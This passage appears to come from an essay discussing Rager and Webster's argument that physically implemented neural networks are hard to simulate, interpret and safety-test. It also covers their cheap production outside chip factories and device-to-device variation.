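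Rager and Webster also consider the objection that researchers could study these networks by simulating them on ordinary computers. They reply that large physical systems are often infeasible to simulate, and that interpreting even a perfect simulation would require new methods. The second reply implies that part of the difficulty comes from the network's design and would remain if the network ran on a graphics processor. The hardware raises two other concerns. It can be produced cheaply outside chip factories, and no two devices are alike, which limits safety testing as it does for other analog chips. Both of these concerns would disappear if the same network ran on graphics processors.
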